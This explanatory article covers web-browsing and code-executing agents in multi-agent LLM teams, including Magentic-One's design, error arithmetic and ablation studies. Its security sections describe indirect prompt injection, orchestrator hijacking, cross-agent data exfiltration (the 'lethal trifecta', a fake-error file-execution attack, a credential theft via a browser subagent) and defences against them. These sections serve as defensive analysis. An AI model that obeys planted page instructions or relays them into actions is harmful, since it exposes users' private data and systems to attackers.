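# Web-browsing and code-executing agents in multi-agent LLM systems

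## The two kinds of agent and how a team uses them

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop in which the model chooses an action and an ordinary program carries it out, then adds the result to what the model reads next. In a multi-agent system, or team, several agents work on one task and send each other messages. Many teams include a web-browsing agent, which can search the web and open pages, and a code-executing agent, which writes programs or shell commands, runs them on a computer and receives their output. Another agent, the orchestrator, usually plans the work, assigns subtasks to the others and decides when the task is done.

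Most of a team's contact with anything outside its conversation is through browsing and code execution. Browsing brings in information the models did not learn in training, and some browsing agents also fill in forms and log in to accounts. Code execution lets the team do exact calculations and create and change files. Both are risky, since a web page can contain text anyone wrote for any purpose, and a command can damage the machine it runs on.

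### The agent loop

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, count a system as agentic if it perceives input from its surroundings, plans and acts over several steps, calls external tools or runs code, and updates its state or memory according to the outcome. One turn of the loop is short enough to write down. At step *t* the model reads a context *c*ₜ and produces an action *a*ₜ. A program carries out the action and returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as the text of a page or the output of a script. The next context is

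*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ

where the plus sign means that the new text goes at the end of the old. The loop stops when the model returns an answer in place of an action. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, its context window, so every page that an agent reads and every log that it prints uses up room.

*Browser use tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The model's first response contains two calls, one to go to the address and one to read the page. The customer's application, rather than the model, runs both calls in order. It returns a confirmation and a list of the page's links, boxes and buttons, each with a label such as "ref_2". On the next turn the model can click "ref_2", which is the link to the getting-started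 page. If one call in a batch fails, the application skips the rest and reports them as not executed, because the model planned them assuming the earlier ones would work.

The surrounding program thus determines what an action can reach. But the action's results enter the same context as the user's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's. Deliberately planting such instructions is an attack called indirect prompt injection.

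### Browsing by fetching and browsing by hand

An agent can browse in two ways. One is search and fetch, where the agent sends a query or an address and gets text back. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists a web search tool and a web fetch tool. Both run on Anthropic's servers, so the customer doesn't need to operate a browser and the agent doesn't click anything.

Controlling a live browser gives an agent more access. Anthropic's browser tool offers the model 27 actions by default, including clicking, typing, dragging and switching tabs, which the customer's application performs in a browser it runs. Anthropic recommends the tool for tasks that require acting on pages and for pages that build their content with JavaScript. The model can identify a button by its label in the accessibility tree, the structured page description that browsers also supply to screen readers, or by pixel coordinates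 on a screenshot. Labels keep working when the layout shifts, while coordinates work for elements that have no useful entry in the tree, such as embedded video. For tasks outside the browser, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets the model control a whole desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

The choice affects how much harm a mistake can do. Fetched text may be false or hostile, but it can do most of its harm only through a later action. In a live browser with a logged-in session, the agent can take that action immediately by submitting a form or changing an account. For tasks that need a login, Anthropic advises using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a human confirm any change to it.

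### Interpreter, shell and executor

A code-executing agent may use an interpreter, which runs a program in one language and returns what it prints, or a shell, which accepts commands to the operating system. An agent with a shell can install software, move files and start other programs. Some products offer both. The oldest version of Anthropic's code execution tool supports only Python, but later versions add Bash (a common shell) and file operations. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, both now run in a sandboxed container, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach. Anthropic also offers a separate Bash tool that runs in the customer's own application, so the customer is responsible for sandboxing it. The browser tool can also run JavaScript in the open page, through an optional action that is off by default.

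A deterministic executor is simpler than either kind of agent. It runs the program or command it receives and returns the output, without using a language model. Some teams list it as a separate agent, although it has no loop and makes no choices. It can't judge whether a program is sensible, so the model that wrote the code or whoever forwarded it has to do that, and the sandbox has to contain whatever they miss.

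### When a tool becomes a separate agent

A single agent can have both a search tool and a code tool, so a developer doesn't have to build a team. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding product Claude Code, suggests using a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. A subagent receives a subtask from another agent, does the reading in its own context window and reports back with only a summary.

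It also gets its own tools, permissions, and system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. A developer defines these in a short file, which also gives the subagent's name, its model, and a description of when to use it. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, searches code but has no tools for writing or editing files. But according to Anthropic, a custom subagent whose file lists no tools inherits all of them, so it can easily have the same powers as the agent that called it.

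A second reason to split tools among agents, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Magentic-One*, is that a model may reason more easily about tools arranged in a hierarchy. The orchestrator chooses between a few agents, and the chosen agent then picks from a short list of clicks or commands. Tyler Payne of Microsoft Research, in the talk *Tool-space Interference*, gives some support to the worry that a model can be given too many tools. OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 tools, and its documentation recommends staying well below 20. Payne and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 public tool servers and found many that offer more than 20 tools, along with some tools that return more than 128,000 tokens (word fragments) in a single response. Their survey documents the crowding but doesn't test whether subagents relieve it. Adding agents can also crowd a system. Fourney and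 colleagues note that agents with no part in a task distract the orchestrator and may lower its performance.

### From prototypes to products

The techniques behind these systems appeared within about two years. In OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a language model answered questions by operating a text-based browser. In ReAct (2022), a model alternated between written reasoning, actions and observations, a cycle that Hossain and colleagues call an engineering blueprint for the agents that followed. In PAL (2022), a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and a Python interpreter ran it. Microsoft's AutoGen (2023) gave developers a framework in which several agents solve a task by conversing and can also execute code.

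Current products often put both abilities back into one agent. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes search and fetch tools that let Claude write and run code to filter results before they enter its context window. Anthropic tested them on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Filtering raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 33.3% to 46.6% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. These are a vendor's figures for its own models, with no other tools switched on, but they suggest that a single agent browses more accurately when it can also run code. Across BrowseComp and a second benchmark, filtering reduced input tokens by 24% on average, but the price-weighted token count for Opus 4.6 rose.

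Consumer products are also combining the two kinds of agent. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a desktop assistant that opens a browser panel whenever a task needs a website. OpenAI closed its standalone Atlas browser after less than a year and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*.

### Magentic-One, step by step

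Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in November 2024, assigns the roles to separate agents, and these roles are documented in detail. Much of the evidence on such teams concerns this design, because its developers have removed its agents one at a time and categorized its errors, and other researchers have tested attacks on it. It consists of an Orchestrator and the four agents it directs.

The work runs in two nested loops. The outer loop starts when a task arrives. The Orchestrator first writes a task ledger, a working memory with four groups: facts that the task gives or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. Looking up facts is mostly work for the browser, and deriving them often requires code. The model can list what it remembers from training as guesses, to show that it is unconfirmed. The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its team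 members and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to an agent. The plan is a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

The inner loop carries out the work. On each pass the Orchestrator fills in a second record, the progress ledger, by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
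5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The Orchestrator answers these questions from the task ledger and the conversation so far, then sends the instruction. When it finds repetition or a lack of progress, it adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments of Fourney and colleagues, once the counter exceeded two, the Orchestrator left the inner loop, wrote down what might have gone wrong and what it had learned, revised the task ledger and made a new plan. All the agents clear their contexts after each new plan, so they lose any finding that the Orchestrator has not copied into the ledger. The team stops when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or when the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and gives a final answer or its best guess.

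WebSurfer, the web-browsing agent, controls a Chromium browser and turns each request into a single action: visiting an address, searching, scrolling, clicking, typing, or reading. It then reports the new state of the page as a screenshot and a written description. To click, it uses a screenshot with the page's elements marked, plus text descriptions of content outside the visible area. The reading actions save time because WebSurfer can answer a question about a whole document in one step, where the Orchestrator would otherwise have to request repeated scrolling.

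FileSurfer does the same for local files, using a read-only preview program that converts PDFs, spreadsheets, audio and other formats into plain marked-up text.

Coder is a language model prompted to write programs and analyse what other agents have collected. ComputerTerminal is a deterministic executor that runs Coder's programs and shell commands. Coder writes a complete new program for every request, even to correct a small error, and it sometimes fails because it relies on a function from an earlier program that is no longer available. ComputerTerminal can also download and install programming libraries, so the team can reach the internet without WebSurfer wherever the sandbox permits network access. Fourney and colleagues ran each benchmark task in a fresh Docker container, a common form of sandbox.

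Every member except ComputerTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In a second configuration, the outer loop and Coder used o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Both models are now about two years old.

Microsoft has since rebuilt Magentic-One on a simpler layer of AutoGen. Microsoft's *Magentic-One* documentation explains how developers can use its individual agents in other teams. Microsoft (2025) then introduced a successor to AutoGen, the Microsoft Agent Framework, and AutoGen went into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported. The Magentic-One pattern reached a stable release in the Agent Framework for both Python and .NET in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

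The pattern keeps Magentic-One's orchestration (the plan, the progress ledger, the stall limit and the reset), but developers now supply the specialists. Microsoft's own example has a manager, a researcher and a coder. Its code gives the coder an interpreter but gives the researcher no search or browsing tool, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have a researcher that depends on what its model learned in training. Microsoft also cautions that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

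### One question, traced through the team

GAIA, one of the benchmarks on which Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One, consists of 465 questions at three levels of difficulty. Each has one short correct answer, and a program marks responses by string comparison. The answers to 165 questions are public, and the other 300 questions form a test set with hidden answers. Many questions require browsing, reading an attached file, or computation. BrowseComp depends much more on search. Both benchmarks mark only the final answer, so an agent can get a question right by guessing or by using a bad source. In late 2024, Magentic-One scored 38% on the GAIA test set in its stronger configuration, compared with 92% for people.

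One GAIA question is which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer must give only the city names, in alphabetical order. Fourney and colleagues list the steps needed to answer it. The table reconstructs how the team would divide those steps, given its design, and does not reproduce a logged run.

| Step | Who acts | Web or code | Content that comes back | Status of the task |
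|---|---|---|---|---|
| List what to look up and what to compute | Orchestrator | Neither | A plan | Nothing found yet |
| Find each president's birthplace | WebSurfer | Web | A list of towns | Towns found, coordinates missing |
| Find the longitude of each town | WebSurfer | Web | A number for each town | Data complete, comparison missing |
| Write a program that picks the two extremes | Coder | Code | The program | Program ready to run |
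| Run the program | ComputerTerminal | Code | Two names, or an error message | Solved, or back to Coder |
| Put the names in the required form | Orchestrator | Neither | The final answer | Done |

The code in this case is a few lines long. If longitudes west of Greenwich are negative, the program takes the towns with the smallest and largest values and sorts the two names. A capable model could probably do that by reading the list, though unlike a program, it might skip a row.

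The web steps take the most work. The web agent performs one action per request, so looking up several dozen towns separately would take dozens of rounds. Fourney and colleagues report that most problems already require dozens of rounds and model calls, perhaps costing several dollars and taking tens of minutes. A page that lists all the coordinates would shorten the search, and so would a script that downloads them.

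The web steps can also introduce errors that calculation can't fix. Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born, is easily the westernmost presidential birthplace. The easternmost is John Adams's birthplace, which was in Braintree, Massachusetts, when he was born and is now in Quincy. Sources use either name. The program would find the right place under both, but a string comparison can reject a correct place if its name differs from the expected one.

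### Content and status reports

The last two columns of the table list content and status reports. Content is the material of the task, which here means the list of towns, the program and the two names, and it goes into the answer. A status report describes how the work is going, for instance that a step has succeeded, that a page is blocked, or that a program needs a missing library. Status reports inform the answers to the five questions, and the last two answers determine which agent acts next and what it is told to do.

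In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator writes the status in the progress ledger, but has to infer it from messages that mix status with results. WebSurfer's description of a page covers whatever the page displays, including a notice such as "access denied". An error message from ComputerTerminal is both program output and the reason to call Coder again.

Microsoft's current framework lets people watching a run distinguish the agents' output from the manager's plan and progress ledger. In the documentation's example, the two arrive as different types of event. Developers can also require a person to approve the plan before work starts. However, the manager still bases its ledger on what the agents send it. If it treats text from a web page as a status report, that text can change which agent the team calls next and what instruction that agent receives. Security researchers call deliberate exploitation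 of this weakness control-flow hijacking.

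## What browsing and code execution should change, in theory

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a team of agents should gain from browsing and running code, and how much more risk it should face. The probabilities below are made up unless the text cites a source. They illustrate how the quantities depend on each other, under assumptions that often don't hold for real teams.

### Missing facts and exact calculation

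Browsing gives a model facts it never learned, such as yesterday's exchange rate. An interpreter correctly multiplies two long numbers when the model might get a digit wrong, but it also runs a faulty program as written.

Many questions need both. Suppose a team has the right fact 20% of the time from memory and 80% of the time with a browser. Suppose it also calculates correctly 50% of the time without an interpreter and 95% of the time with one. If the two chances are independent, multiplying them gives the team's success rate:

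| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| No browser | 10% | 19% |
| Browser | 40% | 76% |

The interpreter adds 9 points to the score of a team without a browser and 36 points to the score of a team with one. This affects how to read an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in performance. Removing the browser from the full team lowers its score by 57 points, and removing the interpreter lowers it by 36. These losses total 93 points, although the two tools together added only 66.

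### Errors over many steps

If a task has *N* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. Ten steps at 95% therefore all succeed about 60% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

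Execution can catch some errors before later steps build on them, because a crash or a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong. If the agent catches and repairs four in five errors this way, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

A model that checks its work by rereading it relies on the same information it used to produce the work. Wang and colleagues cite research in which this kind of self-correction failed to improve reasoning or made it worse, while checks that used outside feedback or independent questions helped. A code interpreter's output counts as outside feedback because the model didn't write it.

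Four in five is probably too high for some errors. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. If the agents repaired everything they flagged, the ten-step task would succeed 96% of the time with explicit errors and 81% with plausible ones. A browsing agent that reads the wrong row of a table produces a plausible wrong value, and a program will usually accept it.

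Handing work between agents can also reduce the gain. If each of the ten steps needs a message to another agent, and one message in 100 garbles the task, the success rate falls from 90% to about 82%.

The formula also assumes that an error ends the run and that earlier errors don't make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues relax the first assumption with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. They give a clean run a 3% chance of contamination at each step, and a contaminated run a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still going. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that catching an error several steps late can still save many runs.

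Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes over a real task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results from the research organisation METR roughly fitted a constant risk for each minute a human would need to do the task. He took this as a hint that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success mostly fell faster than it would if steps were independent, which is consistent with one error leading to others. But Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk declines as a task goes on.

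*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't settle this. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, which leaves the easier ones, so the average risk can fall even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, but only under further assumptions. The ten-step figures are therefore best read as a baseline.

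### Parallel searches

Steps in a row all have to succeed, but when several agents search for the same answer, one success may be enough. If each of *n* independent searches succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each search has a probability *p* = 0.2 of finding the right answer, five independent searches have a 67% chance of finding it at least once. The orchestrator still has to recognise the right answer among the five reports. If it recognises it four times in five, the team answers correctly about 54% of the time. This is one reason to expect parallel search to do best on questions whose answers are easy to check. Experiments comparing teams with single agents have measured the actual gain.

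Agents' searches are rarely independent. Five copies of one model tend to write similar queries, and a shared search engine returns similar pages. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They list a shared model, prompt, retriever or poisoned source as causes of dependence between agents, and warn that agreement among such agents isn't independent support for an answer.

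Suppose instead that the search engine has indexed the right page for only half of the questions. Each search finds the answer 40% of the time for those questions and never for the rest, so a single search still succeeds 20% of the time on average. Five searches now succeed 46% of the time instead of 67%. Adding more copies of the same searcher cannot raise the success rate above 50%, but adding a different search engine could.

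### More pages, more exposure

An agent that reads more pages is also more likely to encounter one with planted instructions, and the same formula gives the risk. If one page in 1,000 contains such instructions, the chance of encountering at least one is 3.9% over 40 pages and 18% over 200.

Parallel search therefore also increases risk. If each searcher reads a different set of 40 pages, going from one searcher to five raises the chance of finding the answer from 20% to 67% (with independent searches) and the chance of opening a hostile page from 3.9% to 18%. If all five read the same 40 pages, the chance of opening a hostile page stays at 3.9%, but any hostile page among them has five chances to mislead an agent.

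A single rate for the whole web is a crude assumption, because attackers choose where to put their pages. Someone who wants to reach coding agents might write a fake installation guide for a popular library. A team looking up how to install that library would face a much higher risk than a team looking up presidents' birthplaces.

A hostile page does not always compromise the agent that reads it. The model may ignore the page's instructions, or the agent may lack the permissions to carry them out. If one in ten encounters with a hostile page leads to a compromise, a 200-page run has about a 2% chance of being compromised, and a service that performs 1,000 such runs would have about 20 compromised runs. Attack experiments have measured success rates for particular teams and attacks.

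Filters also protect less against an attacker who can keep rewording a page until one version gets through. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, and that in web security this is a failing grade. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give the attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

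### Permissions that combine across a team

What an attacker gains from a compromise depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's planted instruction to fetch the private data and send it out.

Suppose a developer divides these abilities among three agents:

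- The reader opens untrusted pages, but it has no private data and can't send anything out.
- The records agent can open customers' files, but it never sees the web.
- The coder runs code with network access, but it can't open customers' files or web pages.

None of these agents has the trifecta alone, but the team has it if they can exchange free text through an orchestrator. The reader opens a hostile page and reports its text, in which the attacker claims that the site needs a customer's file and a short script before it will load. The orchestrator requests the file from the records agent, which is allowed to open it, and passes it to the coder with the script. The coder runs the script, which uploads the file to the attacker without any agent having exceeded its permissions.

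*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) defines a team as a directed graph whose points are agents and whose arrows are the connections between them. In these terms, the developer has to check the permissions along every path as well as those of each agent. Shared files count as connections too, since agents can use them to pass secrets, as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), a company-led preprint, points out.

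The trifecta often needs fewer than three agents. An ordinary web-browsing agent already has two of the three abilities, because it receives web content and can send out stolen text in the addresses it opens. Willison describes an attack that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity coding tool. A poisoned integration guide got the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then have a browser subagent send them out by visiting a malicious site.

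A single agent with all three abilities would be exposed too, so dividing them among agents isn't necessarily worse. But anyone who checks the agents separately can miss the danger. Checking tool calls separately can cause the same problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case in which a single agent had two tools, one that fetched web pages and one that read files. Each call looked valid on its own, and the harm was visible only in the whole sequence.

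Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because "change state" also covers code that deletes files without sending anything out. Each of the three agents would pass if a developer checked them separately, but Meta's stated aim is to break the path from hostile input to harmful action, and that path spans the whole team.

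### The confused deputy

Computer security named this kind of failure the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory.

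A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it. In this case, the compiler had the right to change the billing file, but the user did not. The compiler acted on both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

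In a team, both the agent that reads content and the orchestrator can become confused deputies. Triedman and colleagues argue that orchestrators trust subagents to report accurately, so an attacker's request looks legitimate when a subagent relays it. In their simplest example, a file contains a fake error message saying the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the code-executing agent to run the file.

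Language models make the problem harder than it was at Tymshare. The compiler could have kept the user's file name and its own in separate variables, but a model reads the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text. Willison argues that it can't reliably judge an instruction by its origin. Checking the agent's login doesn't help much either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorized, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

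Research has concentrated on the start of this chain. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security. About two-thirds dealt with attacks on what a model reads, such as prompt injection, and 3.5% dealt with the security of code execution.

### Why splitting permissions can still help

The three-agent example assumes that any agent's text can reach any other agent. If the developer restricts these messages, dividing the permissions can protect the system.

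Suppose the reader only has to find the longitude of a town, and an ordinary program rejects any report that isn't a number between −180 and 180. A hostile page could still supply a false longitude and make the team's answer wrong, but it couldn't pass a request for a customer's file to the other agents. The developer could also stop the records agent's output from reaching the coder, or run the coder in a sandbox without network access. A single agent with every permission has no internal boundary where a program could check the number's format, because the whole page is already in its context.

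Agents can exchange free text more safely if that text can't authorize actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes treating subagents' messages as data and taking authorization only from a signed record that the models can't alter. The design can also prevent two actions from happening in the same session, such as reading a private file and sending a message outside the company. Hegelich and colleagues propose tracking where data came from as it moves through shared files, so that the restrictions on a secret still apply after one agent saves it and another reads it.

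Restrictions make the team less flexible. A reader that can return only a number can't explain that two towns share a name or that the page is out of date. Triedman and colleagues note that their attack exploits the same responsiveness to error reports that makes teams effective on ordinary tasks. Particular defences have to be tested to find out how much usefulness a team loses for a given amount of protection.

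## Experiments that remove the browser or the interpreter

The previous section calculated gains from invented success rates. Researchers estimate real gains with ablations, which run the same tasks with and without one component. If the full system scores *S* and the reduced system scores *R*, the component added *S* − *R* percentage points, or (*S* − *R*)/*S* of the full system's score. For example, a fall from 30% to 20% is a loss of 10 percentage points, or a third of the score.

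The effect of removing a component depends on what the remaining components can do in its place. A browser and a terminal that can download pages can partly substitute for each other, so removing either may reduce performance only a little, even if removing both would reduce it a lot.

### Magentic-One without one of its agents

In 2024, Fourney and colleagues removed agents from Magentic-One, running on GPT-4o, and tested the remaining system on the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. Removing FileSurfer reduced performance the most, by 39%, while removing Coder and its executor, ComputerTerminal, reduced it the least, by 21%. These drops are relative. The full GPT-4o system answered 32.3% of GAIA's hidden test questions correctly, and from that score the drops would be about 13 and 7 percentage points.

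Replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next reduced performance by 31%. This change removed the plan, both ledgers, the loop detection and the explicit instructions all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The agents' ranking partly reflects GAIA's mix of questions. Many questions at level 2, the largest group, come with an attached file, which makes FileSurfer valuable. WebSurfer mattered most at level 1. A benchmark without attachments would probably rank the agents differently.

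In some logged cases, the remaining agents also worked around the missing ones. On one task that seemed to require running code, the team without Coder and ComputerTerminal had FileSurfer read the code and predict its output, which gave the right answer. On another, the team without FileSurfer looked for an online PDF viewer. The 21% loss therefore measures the difference between running code and using whatever the team could improvise instead.

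### A team of small models

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar team from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The orchestrator writes out its reasoning before it acts. It can call a web searcher, a file inspector and a coder that runs Python, and it keeps short records of earlier steps in a structured memory.

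The experiments tested the team on GAIA and four other benchmarks. MuSiQue questions combine facts from several documents, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The table omits the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because the team scored at most 4% on it with or without each component. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in the column headings.

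| Component removed | GAIA (165) | MuSiQue (200) | GPQA Diamond (198) | AIME (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| Web searcher | 13.3 | 4.0 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Coder | 21.2 | 15.5 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| File inspector | 16.4 | – | – | – |
| Structured memory | 21.8 | 18.0 | 50.5 | 36.7 |

Without the web searcher, the team got 22 GAIA questions right instead of 38, a relative drop of 42%. Without the coder, it got three fewer right, a relative drop of 8%. On AIME and GPQA, it did slightly better without the coder, getting three and two more questions right, respectively.

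Żywot and colleagues found that once the orchestrator reasoned before acting, the team made no tool calls on AIME, and its calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5. If the full team never called the coder on AIME, bad answers from the coder can't have misled it there. The three extra correct answers probably come from chance, or from a prompt that no longer described the coder.

### Why a tool can lower the score

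In the same study, Żywot and colleagues also found that tools can lower a model's score. They gave a single Qwen3-8B model direct access to the tools, with its written reasoning switched off. Its GAIA score rose from 4.8% to 15.2%, but its GPQA score fell from 44.9% to 39.9%. Experts wrote the GPQA questions to be hard even for skilled non-experts who can search the web, so a quick search is more likely to return something irrelevant than the answer.

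Żywot and colleagues describe two failures in which the model relied more on the search tool than on its own memory. In one, the model already had the right value of an identifier, but the search returned a different one and the coder used it to compute a wrong result. In the other, every search came back empty and the model gave no answer, although it might have answered correctly from memory.

A larger model size alone did not prevent this loss. Without written reasoning, tools lowered the GPQA score of Qwen3-32B by 6.5 points and that of Qwen3-8B, a quarter of its size, by 5 points. With written reasoning, the larger model lost only 1 point and the smaller one 4.5.

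Results also depend on the harness, the program that supplies the model's tools and instructions and runs the agent loop. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, each tested with a Qwen and a Kimi model on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME. Average accuracy fell in three of the four model-benchmark combinations with ZeroClaw and rose in three of the four with OpenCode.

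One of the OpenCode results shows how an average can mislead. Without tools, Kimi solved 29 of the 30 AIME problems on all four attempts, for 116 correct attempts out of 120. With tools it was less consistent, with only 104 correct attempts, but it solved every problem at least once, including the one it had always failed without them.

### Search, browser and terminal removed separately

"Browsing" covers several tools, and *SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed them one at a time. The researchers used OpenHands, an open-source harness, with the model Qwen3.5-122B on 50 GAIA tasks. They divided the harness into 27 modules and ran each task once with each module missing. Their reference for each task was the median result across all 27 removals, which gives an average success rate of 60%.

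| Module removed | Success rate | *p*-value | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 44% | 0.022 | 640,000 |
| Terminal | 50% | 0.084 | 577,000 |
| Delegation to other agents | 52% | 0.022 | 491,000 |
| Page fetching | 54% | 0.042 | 515,000 |
| Live browser | 62% | 0.670 | 480,000 |
| File editor | 70% | 0.971 | 437,000 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a drop at least this large if removing the module made no real difference. With 27 modules, a researcher should expect one or two values below 0.05 by chance. Gao and colleagues found three, for search, page fetching and delegation.

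Search helped far more than the live browser on these tasks. GAIA questions ask for a fact or a number, which an agent can usually get by fetching text, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that involve filling in forms or logging in. Agents without search or a terminal used more tokens than agents missing any other module and still failed more often, which suggests that they spent the extra tokens on workarounds.

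Gao and colleagues then removed modules in groups and ran 60 other GAIA tasks three times each. The full harness succeeded in 29.4% of runs, and a version with 24 of the 27 modules removed succeeded in 35%. The three modules kept under their selection rule were search, page fetching and delegation, so the best-scoring version had neither a terminal nor a live browser. Removing those three as well lowered the success rate to 14.4%. The rise from 29.4% to 35% is ten more successes in 180 runs and could be due to chance, but the later drop is much larger.

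This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which removing the terminal alone appeared to lower the score by 10 points. That drop may have been partly chance, or the terminal may help only in combination with modules that the smaller harness also lacked.

How well an agent works without a tool depends on which other tools it still has. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On 72 problems, they could do without a specialised search engine for Lean's library as long as they could still search the library's files directly. Two ways of running Lean code, an interactive session and a full build, were also partly interchangeable.

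PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, is at the other extreme. When Gao and colleagues removed its paper search tool, it got none of 50 questions right, because the rest of the system had no papers to work on. In most of their other removal experiments, it got between 32% and 42% right.

### Frontier models with and without tools

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Databricks, a data company, tested the leading models of March 2026 in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026). Its 133 questions are about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins going back to 1939. About 62% require data analysis beyond basic arithmetic, such as fitting a regression line.

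GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered fewer than 3% of questions correctly when given only the question. Web search raised GPT-5.4's score from under 1% to 11.3%, and no model reached 12%. Databricks had discarded questions that earlier models could answer from memory, so the scores without tools were bound to be low. The scores with search understate what browsing can do, because each model had to search and reason within a single response. Opus 4.6 reached its output limit before answering in about 80% of cases.

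Finding the right page was the main obstacle. When Databricks gave the models the pages each question needed, their scores rose to 36–57%, or to 56–65% if software had first converted the pages to clean text.

Databricks also gave the same pages to full agents, which had a shell and a code interpreter as well as search. This provides a rough comparison of the same models with and without code:

| Model | Pages supplied as | Single response with search | Agent with search, shell and code |
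|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | PDF | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Clean text | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | PDF | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Clean text | 57.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | PDF | 52.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Clean text | 56.4% | 46.6% |

Claude scored higher as an agent, Gemini scored lower, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on clean text. These results are surprising for a benchmark that involves so much computation. Perhaps a strong reasoning model can do much of the arithmetic in writing, so the interpreter helps it less than it would help a weaker model.

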